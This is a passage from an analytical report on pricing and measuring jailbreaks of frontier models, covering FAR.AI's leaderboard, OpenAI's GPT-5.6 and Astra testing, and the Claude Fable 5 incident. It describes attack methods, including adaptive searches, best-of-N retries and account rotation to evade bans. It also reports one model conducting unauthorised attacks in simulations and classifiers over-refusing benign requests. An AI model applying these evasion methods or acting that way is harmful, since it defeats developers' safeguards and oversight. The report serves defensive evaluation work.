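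Oddly, the bound is the same with and without screening. If almost no candidate passes the screen, testing one takes about 8 attempts instead of 103, so the bound should fall to about $1,100. The bound is also the same for every model, although the price of an attempt should differ between them. Timm and colleagues most likely calculated one ceiling for all the models and assumed that nearly every candidate gets the full 103 attempts. In that case, the $14,200 bound applies to an attacker who doesn't screen, and $1,100 is a better guide for one who does.

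This weakens the headline claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold, which compares a $58 average for Grok 4.5 with the $14,200 bound. A fairer comparison assumes no screening for any model. The median cost across the five domains is then $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 bound is about 15 times the first figure and 4 times the second, and the true gaps may be much larger because the bound is a minimum. The ranking is well supported, because chance can't plausibly explain 63 successes against one model, 18 against another and none against the rest.

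### Counting queries, computing and time

Developers may stop an attacker before API fees do, because they can cap the number of requests or suspend an account that sends too many suspicious ones. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares attacks by the share of harmful requests they get answered within the same number of calls to the target model.

A re-test of 11 attacks found that their ranking depended on the number of calls allowed per request. Two of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, show this. One used a second language model to refine its prompts, while the other simply sent randomly altered copies of the request. After five calls per request, the refinement attack had the higher success rate, 60.5% against 43.5%. After 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, with 96% against 91.5%. A developer that suspends accounts after five suspicious requests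 should therefore worry more about the refinement attack, while one that sets no limit should worry at least as much about the random attack.

He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately, because the target's developer can't limit them. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, 3.9 per request on average, made heavy use of the attacker's model. They also reset the budget for each request, whereas FAR.AI prices a technique that an attacker can reuse across a whole domain.

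Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure computing instead. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the requests, including those performed by the target, the attacker's model and the judge. In one family of open-weight models, a gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to break the 7-billion-parameter version as the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while a low-compute attack using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much. After ten tries, the template attack's success rate was 99% on the smaller model and 94% on the larger, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of this difference in effort.

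The compute needed for a jailbreak also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm within one safety-trained model, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. None of these attacks needed much compute in absolute terms. Even the gradient attack took at most ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or three minutes each. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open-weight models and no adaptive attacks. Their measure would also be hard to use on commercial models because outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed system, as He and colleagues point out.

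A tester who can't afford a large budget can try to predict what it would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each request 100 times and use the results to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their method allows for some requests being harder than others. If a share F of requests has resisted n tries, the share still resisting after N tries is about

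F × (n/N)^a,

where a describes how quickly the stubborn requests give way.

Suppose that 40% of requests resist 100 tries and a is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, about 16% will still resist. If every request had the same chance of success per try, only 0.01% would. Solving the formula for the number of tries gives 3,200 for a 90% success rate and about 18,000 for 95%. The last few requests account for most of the cost, so an attacker who needs one particular answer may pay a very different amount from one who will accept any.

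The predictions for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues assume that tries are independent and that the developer doesn't intervene. The method also needs some successful tries, so it couldn't have replaced FAR.AI's bound for the two models that were never jailbroken.

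Skilled labor may be the largest cost of jailbreaking a well-defended model. According to Davies, UK government testers needed seven hours for some models, and that time would probably cost more than the API fees FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a price leaves out

The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares these grades with the scores security teams already give software flaws. The grades could complement FAR.AI's price, because a $100 jailbreak matters much less if the answers it produces are no better than a textbook's.

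A model can also be expensive to jailbreak because it refuses too much. FAR.AI didn't test harmless requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question would do very well on its leaderboard. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 began to reply, but the test didn't measure how many students' questions it would also block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. The index includes some common attacks but doesn't estimate what they cost.

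FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, and developers have released newer models since July. Gray Swan tests many of these, but reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November tests using requests about chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These averages can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether the successes came from one reusable technique or from many that each worked once. We therefore can't tell from them whether Gemini 4 Neon costs more to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

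## GPT-5.6: three test scopes, different results

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attack combinations and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. But before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI's safety report on the release, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes the institute's work, a large automated search, and attacks by outside firms. Together with FAR.AI's test, these cover three scopes: a developer attacking its own system, invited outsiders with inside information, and a paying customer with none.

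### The automated search

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse harmful requests. In two of the three models, Sol and the cheaper Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity and can pause a reply while another check runs. In all three, a fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model checks those conversations and blocks dangerous replies. OpenAI can also restrict or close accounts.

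OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. That is about 80 years of computing. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million.

A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but leave the model too confused to be useful. OpenAI therefore ran the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model may take hundreds of actions:

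| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two results show that the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, so the drop to 10% came from the blocking. The attack was found through an adaptive search, but the final 0% comes from a static re-test, in which OpenAI ran the same attack again after fixing the safeguards. It shows that the fix worked against that attack, but not that a new search would fail.

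OpenAI also tested the models without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 and responded safely to slightly fewer severe biological requests (94.3% compared with 95.8%). Most of the improvement in GPT-5.6's defences therefore came from outside the model, and a tester who attacked only the model would have missed it.

The outer layers protect some domains better than others. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the monitors caught 94.8% of dangerous conversations about biology but only 80.6% of dangerous cyber conversations.

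### Invited attackers

Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, using both people and automated tools. They looked for techniques that worked on several harmful requests, and OpenAI then tried the successful techniques on longer tasks. The company reports that it mitigated all the firms' findings before launch.

The UK institute tested in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. Some of its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without reducing its performance on public benchmarks.

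By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but it doesn't report that the institute re-tested the last fixes. A re-test might have found another universal jailbreak, since one had followed each earlier set of fixes. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Testing of GPT-5.5 three months earlier had gone much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that an expert at the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI found that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that outside experts had discovered in other testing, but this result also covers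 only known attacks.

### Why FAR.AI found nothing

The tests of GPT-5.6 differed in several ways at once:

| Tester | Attacks | Inside information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Adaptive | The developer's own | Best jailbreak solved 10% of cyber tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four private firms | Adaptive | The monitor's reasoning and its verdicts | Findings that OpenAI mitigated before launch |
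| UK institute | Adaptive | The same, plus the exact policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | Static | None | No universal jailbreak in five domains |

The most important difference is probably that FAR.AI's attacks were static, whereas the institute's experts could study each failed attack and change their approach. The re-tests by Nasr and colleagues showed how much adapting attacks can matter.

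Skill also matters. Even FAR.AI's expert pool wasn't tailored to any model. The institute, by contrast, has a team that attacks such systems full-time and had already broken GPT-5.5, so it could build on what it knew about OpenAI's safeguards.

The institute attacked pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI attacked the product that customers could buy. Some of FAR.AI's combinations might have worked in June. But the later fixes can't have removed every weakness, because someone has since found a universal cyber jailbreak for Sol, as AI Frontiers reported.

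The choice of domain only partly explains the different results, because both testers tried cyber requests and their results differ there. In biology, chemistry and the other domains, OpenAI reports no universal jailbreak by the institute, and nothing in its account contradicts FAR.AI's result.

The testers also set different thresholds. A technique that worked on half of the requests would not have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The institute looked at whether a jailbroken model could complete long tasks, which is closer to what a serious attacker needs.

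Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because no test changed one at a time. A developer could find out cheaply by giving the same experts the same number of hours twice, first with a customer's access and then with inside information. (The order matters, since experts can't forget what they have learned.)

### Expert hours as a measure

The UK institute often reports a jailbreak's difficulty as the time an expert needs to develop it. This measure includes the skilled labour that API fees leave out, but Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". Readers need to know several things before comparing two such figures.

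The 40-fold rise in effort between two models comes from two tests of biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute broke the first model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the second. The change in technique matters as much as the change in time, because anyone could have copied the first attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop the second attack.

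Each figure is a single observation, however, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

1/(1 + r).

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, and luck alone would produce a gap this large in only about 2.3% of comparisons, so the rise is probably real. A tenfold gap would be much weaker evidence, because luck would produce it 9% of the time. Under the same assumption, the six hours for GPT-5.5 give a 95% confidence interval for the average that runs from under two hours to more than 200. Experts don't really search this way, because they try their best ideas first, but the calculation shows that a single timing is weak evidence of the average.

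Results depend on the topic as much as on the model. Davies's figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content came from a single model. He thinks such gaps explain why reports about the same model seem to contradict each other. The developer publishes strong results for a protected topic, and within days people post toxic replies on an unprotected one. The institute says the gaps arise because developers often build extra monitors for a single category of misuse, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, which may be why GPT-5.6's monitors caught fewer of the dangerous cyber conversations. Because the topics differ, comparing the six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with the seven hours for another model's biological ones can't show whether safeguards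 got better or worse.

More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. The institute attributes the gains in robustness mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards.

Hour counts also depend on whose work they include. In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its model Claude guarded by classifiers that screened requests and replies. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak. Comparing that total with the seven hours the institute took to break another system doesn't show how much harder Anthropic's system is to break, because the total includes time spent by beginners, people who gave up and people who repeated each other's ideas, while the institute's figure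 covers only experts who succeeded.

Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If next year's model also takes the same team seven hours, its safeguards may well be stronger than this year's, because the team will have had another year of practice. But seven hours is still the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to release the model, since real attackers will also have had that year to improve.

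### What testers can see that customers can't

OpenAI gave the UK institute what it calls *grey-box* access, meaning some inside information but not the model's weights. The institute could read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block a reply, that model's verdict on each attempt, and the exact wording of the policy it enforces. The private firms saw the reasoning and the verdicts.

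A tester who sees the monitor's reasoning learns why the system blocked something, while a customer learns only that it did. Similarly, an attacker on an image classifier learns more from its scores than from a label alone. The test therefore represents a stronger attacker than an ordinary customer, perhaps someone who has obtained internal documents or slowly worked out how the monitor behaves.

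This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before criminals do, but it means that "within hours" probably understates how long an equally skilled customer would need. The size of the difference is unclear, since inside information helped the attack on MELON but the attack usually worked without it. However, real attackers can keep trying for months after the tests end.

Other conditions can make a test less demanding than real use. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the list of malicious requests, so the perfect success rate applies only to requests OpenAI had thought of.

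Whether testers' accounts can be suspended may matter more than any other test condition. Developers may exempt testers from suspension, since otherwise a test could end after a few dozen suspicious messages. In its description of the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI explains what the testers could see but not whether it could have suspended their accounts. If the testers were exempt, the tests measured the safeguards against an attacker who can fail any number of times without being suspended.

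### Why account bans belong in the test

OpenAI's argument for its safeguards assumes that failed attempts set an attacker back. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so that frequent refusals or bans would slow them down. In cybersecurity, it says that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. A universal jailbreak would work on every turn, but OpenAI argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially.

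That last step holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a task takes m turns and each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds with probability q. If the attacker can simply retry a blocked turn, the expected number of attempts is

m/q,

which grows in proportion to the length of the task. With 50 turns and a 50% chance each time, it is 100 attempts. If a single block forces the attacker to start again from the beginning, the expected number of starts is

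(1/q)^m,

or about a million billion. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. What moves an attacker from the first case towards the second is some lasting consequence of failure, such as a closed account, and a test that removes the consequence can't show whether OpenAI's argument is right.

In February 2026, the UK institute, AISI, reported that an automated search could find universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems for a few hundred dollars, but that it set off very many flags on the way. Whether such a search is cheap in practice depends on what the developer does about the flags. Let C be the attacker's spending on queries, F the number of flags before success, f the number of flags an account survives, and a the cost of a new account. If the attacker can carry on the search from one account to the next, the total is roughly

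C + (F/f) × a.

In a hypothetical search, an attacker pays $300 in fees and triggers 50,000 flags, and each new account costs $10. If the developer closes an account after 20 flags, the attacker needs 2,500 accounts and spends $25,300 in total. If the developer waits for 1,000 flags, the attacker needs 50 accounts and spends $800. The model and its filters are the same in both cases, and a tester exempt from bans would report $300 for either system.

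Account-level monitoring should therefore be in scope for any test that estimates how much money or time misuse takes. Testers who are exempt from enforcement can still record every flag, so that the developer can work out when it would have closed the account. But this is a static test of the monitoring, because someone who expected to lose the account would behave differently. A stronger test would give some testers ordinary accounts, leave enforcement on, and count how many accounts they lose before they succeed.

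Such a test also has to cover the different ways people reach a model. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an account, the company may review it, block more of its requests, limit its access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend it. But an API account may belong to a business with thousands of users, and OpenAI can trace a flag to one of them only if the business sends a *safety identifier*, an optional code that distinguishes its users.

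Strict enforcement harms legitimate users too. A security researcher looking for flaws in her employer's software may send much the same requests as a criminal. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and offers verified defenders a separate programme with fewer restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards also block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A test of enforcement should count the honest accounts restricted as well as the attackers stopped.

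### Astra and the other GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking it could therefore do more harm than jailbreaking GPT-5.6.

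Astra also appears harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gap may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. The fixed jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use prompts that attacking models had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to look worse. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive multi-turn attacks.

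OpenAI put one part of its automated search at 200,000 GPU hours. The figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same computing, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable.

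The firms' clean result is encouraging, but OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing doesn't mention the UK institute (AISI), which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. AISI did examine Astra for a different problem, and reported in September that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding is about what the model does without a malicious user, so it can't replace a jailbreak test.

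Account monitoring now affects how Astra itself responds. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitors consider more context. A tester with a clean account faces a more permissive system than an attacker whom OpenAI has flagged. Testing only with a clean account may overstate how much a persistent attacker could get, and testing only with a flagged account would miss whatever the attacker gets before OpenAI notices.

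GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models released later in September, use the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The institute's findings on GPT-5.6 are therefore more relevant to these two models than to Astra, although OpenAI may have fixed more weaknesses since July.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI began embedding some outside assessors in the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says the assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

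At least two of the four will mostly study possible threats from the model itself, rather than from users trying to jailbreak it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither project would provide the independent re-test that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 lacked.

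Critics say the programme gives assessors too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

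According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, since publishing a working one would help attackers, but the delay is most useful if the assessor can then check the fix. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If jailbreak testers had the same right, they could say whether OpenAI could suspend their accounts and whether they had re-tested the final safeguards.

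## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak that took a model offline

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from every user for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they had no shared way to measure the danger.

### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent the public from using that ability.

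Within three days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass those safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes a flurry of calls between the White House and Anthropic, followed by a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick just after 5 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

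On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the bypass produced

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who gives more detail in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it gave much the same help when given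 ordinary defensive requests. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other products didn't already offer.

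However, testing the bypass on easy flaws can't show what it would do with hard ones. A tester would have to use it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. OpenAI did something similar when it ran a jailbroken GPT-5.6 on a full set of cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but its published comparison doesn't establish that.

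### Why the government acted

Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. If that is true, the public had access to a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards.

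The government also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

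A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Most of these accounts come from interested parties, many of them unnamed, so it is hard to tell who was being unreasonable.

Concern about China may also have contributed to the order. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor could not establish which organisation had accessed Mythos or how. But such a concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model never had most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way past them is a weak reason to restrict it.

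CyberScoop reports that dozens of outside security specialists signed an open letter opposing the order, and that Senator Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but it doesn't help much in judging the jailbreak, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

The government's worry also had some support. Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. According to Anthropic's own report on the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. This is stronger evidence of a possible danger than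 what Moussouris describes, because serious attacks usually take many steps. Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours of testing, and FAR.AI found none in July, but neither result rules out narrower ones.

CNAS expects more jailbreaks of every model and concludes that the government needs a standing process for judging how serious each one is. If every jailbreak justified a suspension, no model could stay online. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't cover how hard it is to find a prompt that gets past the guardrails or what an attacker gains from it.

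### The safety margin

Anthropic relies partly on classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine in some security jobs but can also be part of a crime.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
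- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all prohibited or high-risk requests. It also deliberately blocks a large share of low-risk requests and accepts blocking some benign ones. These blocked but probably harmless requests make up the *safety margin*, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score at least 70. A developer with no safety margin blocks requests from 70 upwards, while a more cautious one blocks them from 40 upwards. An attacker then finds a way of wording requests that lowers every score by 20 points:

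| Request | Original score | Disguised score | Limit of 70 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an attack tool | 85 | 65 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Find a well-known flaw | 55 | 35 | Allowed | Allowed |

With the limit at 40, the disguise works only for the request that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and on 30 June it classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

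The margin protects less against a stronger disguise. One that lowered scores by 50 points would get the attack tool past either limit. Attackers can also learn from requests near the border. According to CNAS, the automated attack that the UK institute published in February 2026 starts with near-misses and works towards fully harmful requests. A success inside the margin may therefore be harmless itself but still help someone find a worse jailbreak.

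### The fix and its price

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, as did OpenAI's re-test after its own fixes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".

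It is also unclear how much harm this fix prevents. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The new classifier keeps very little from attackers if Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed nothing more, but it is much more valuable if the bypass could have reached Mythos 5's abilities, as officials feared.

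The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber hostile ones. For example, if 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, a rise of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would block about 5,000 more harmless requests, while the classifier would stop at most 100 hostile ones.

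Within days of the model's return, users complained that it restricted more coding tasks and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered the classifier by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks. Moussouris argued in July that such refusals leave software less secure, because the flaws remain whether or not a model will help defenders find them.

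Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes the margin less disruptive, since most users still get an answer. Anthropic defends the margin by saying it allowed the company to release the model's other abilities widely. The company plans to block high-risk security work only until it can better identify legitimate users. Better identification would help professional defenders more than a wider margin does, but it would do little for a student or hobbyist who can't prove who they are.

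### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS), on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or significant help to experts, that could have severe consequences.
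- *Breadth* measures how many kinds of target or attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

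Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

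Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, as the steps between levels are meant to. But it treats the criteria as interchangeable. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three criteria has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might give a single skilled team an extremely dangerous tool, while the second might give many people a slightly better scanner. Assessors can distinguish the two only by using their discretion to raise the level.

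Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, and assessors could have raised the level further because the flaw was new, hard to find and present in many systems. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the capability gain would be 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The scoring would stop there, at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak technique were public and worked on the first try.

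*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two other examples, one at each end of the scale. Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack, and a CJS-0 rating to a textbook attack on databases.

If Anthropic's findings are right, the Amazon technique would score at or near 0 for capability gain. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would have scored it high. The scale would have narrowed their disagreement to a question that testers could then have answered in days by trying the technique on harder flaws.

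### Where the scores can mislead

Because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak's severity rating can fall without anyone fixing it. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model will be rated less severe. Each company could then cite the others as a reason not to fix its own jailbreaks.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a decision about a single jailbreak, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere mainly inconveniences honest users. But the baseline should include only tools that will remain available. A rival company can tighten its safeguards next month, but nobody can recall a scanner that thousands of people have downloaded. Assessors could also record how dangerous the output is in absolute terms, so that regulators would notice if several models offered the same dangerous help.

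Another problem is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages them to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't prevent this, since the developer chooses the scores that go into the calculation. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent organization maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws.

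Published criteria at least let outsiders challenge a score, if they can see the evidence. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against other companies' models. This would be a check on officials as well as developers, since an official who has ordered a suspension also has a reason to defend the original judgement.

Discoverability is the hardest criterion to score in advance, because a developer can't see who else is looking. Suppose each of nine other skilled teams independently has a 20% chance of finding a technique. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. A trusted reporter's silence doesn't reduce that chance, so a discoverability score of 0 seems too low even if the reporter keeps the technique confidential. If the six companies in Fox Business's account found the Fable 5 workaround separately within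 days, it deserved a high score even though none of them published it.

Assessors can revise a score when a technique spreads, but by then attackers may have used it. A random search like FAR.AI's would give an earlier estimate, because if many random combinations of public techniques produce the same result, attackers will probably find one soon.

None of the four criteria covers what a jailbroken model can do in a particular deployment. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more serious against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, the standard severity score in software security, had the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision method that gives more weight to circumstances. CNAS's own scheme for jailbreaks partly addresses the problem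 by distinguishing whether a technique works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent.

### Reporting a jailbreak

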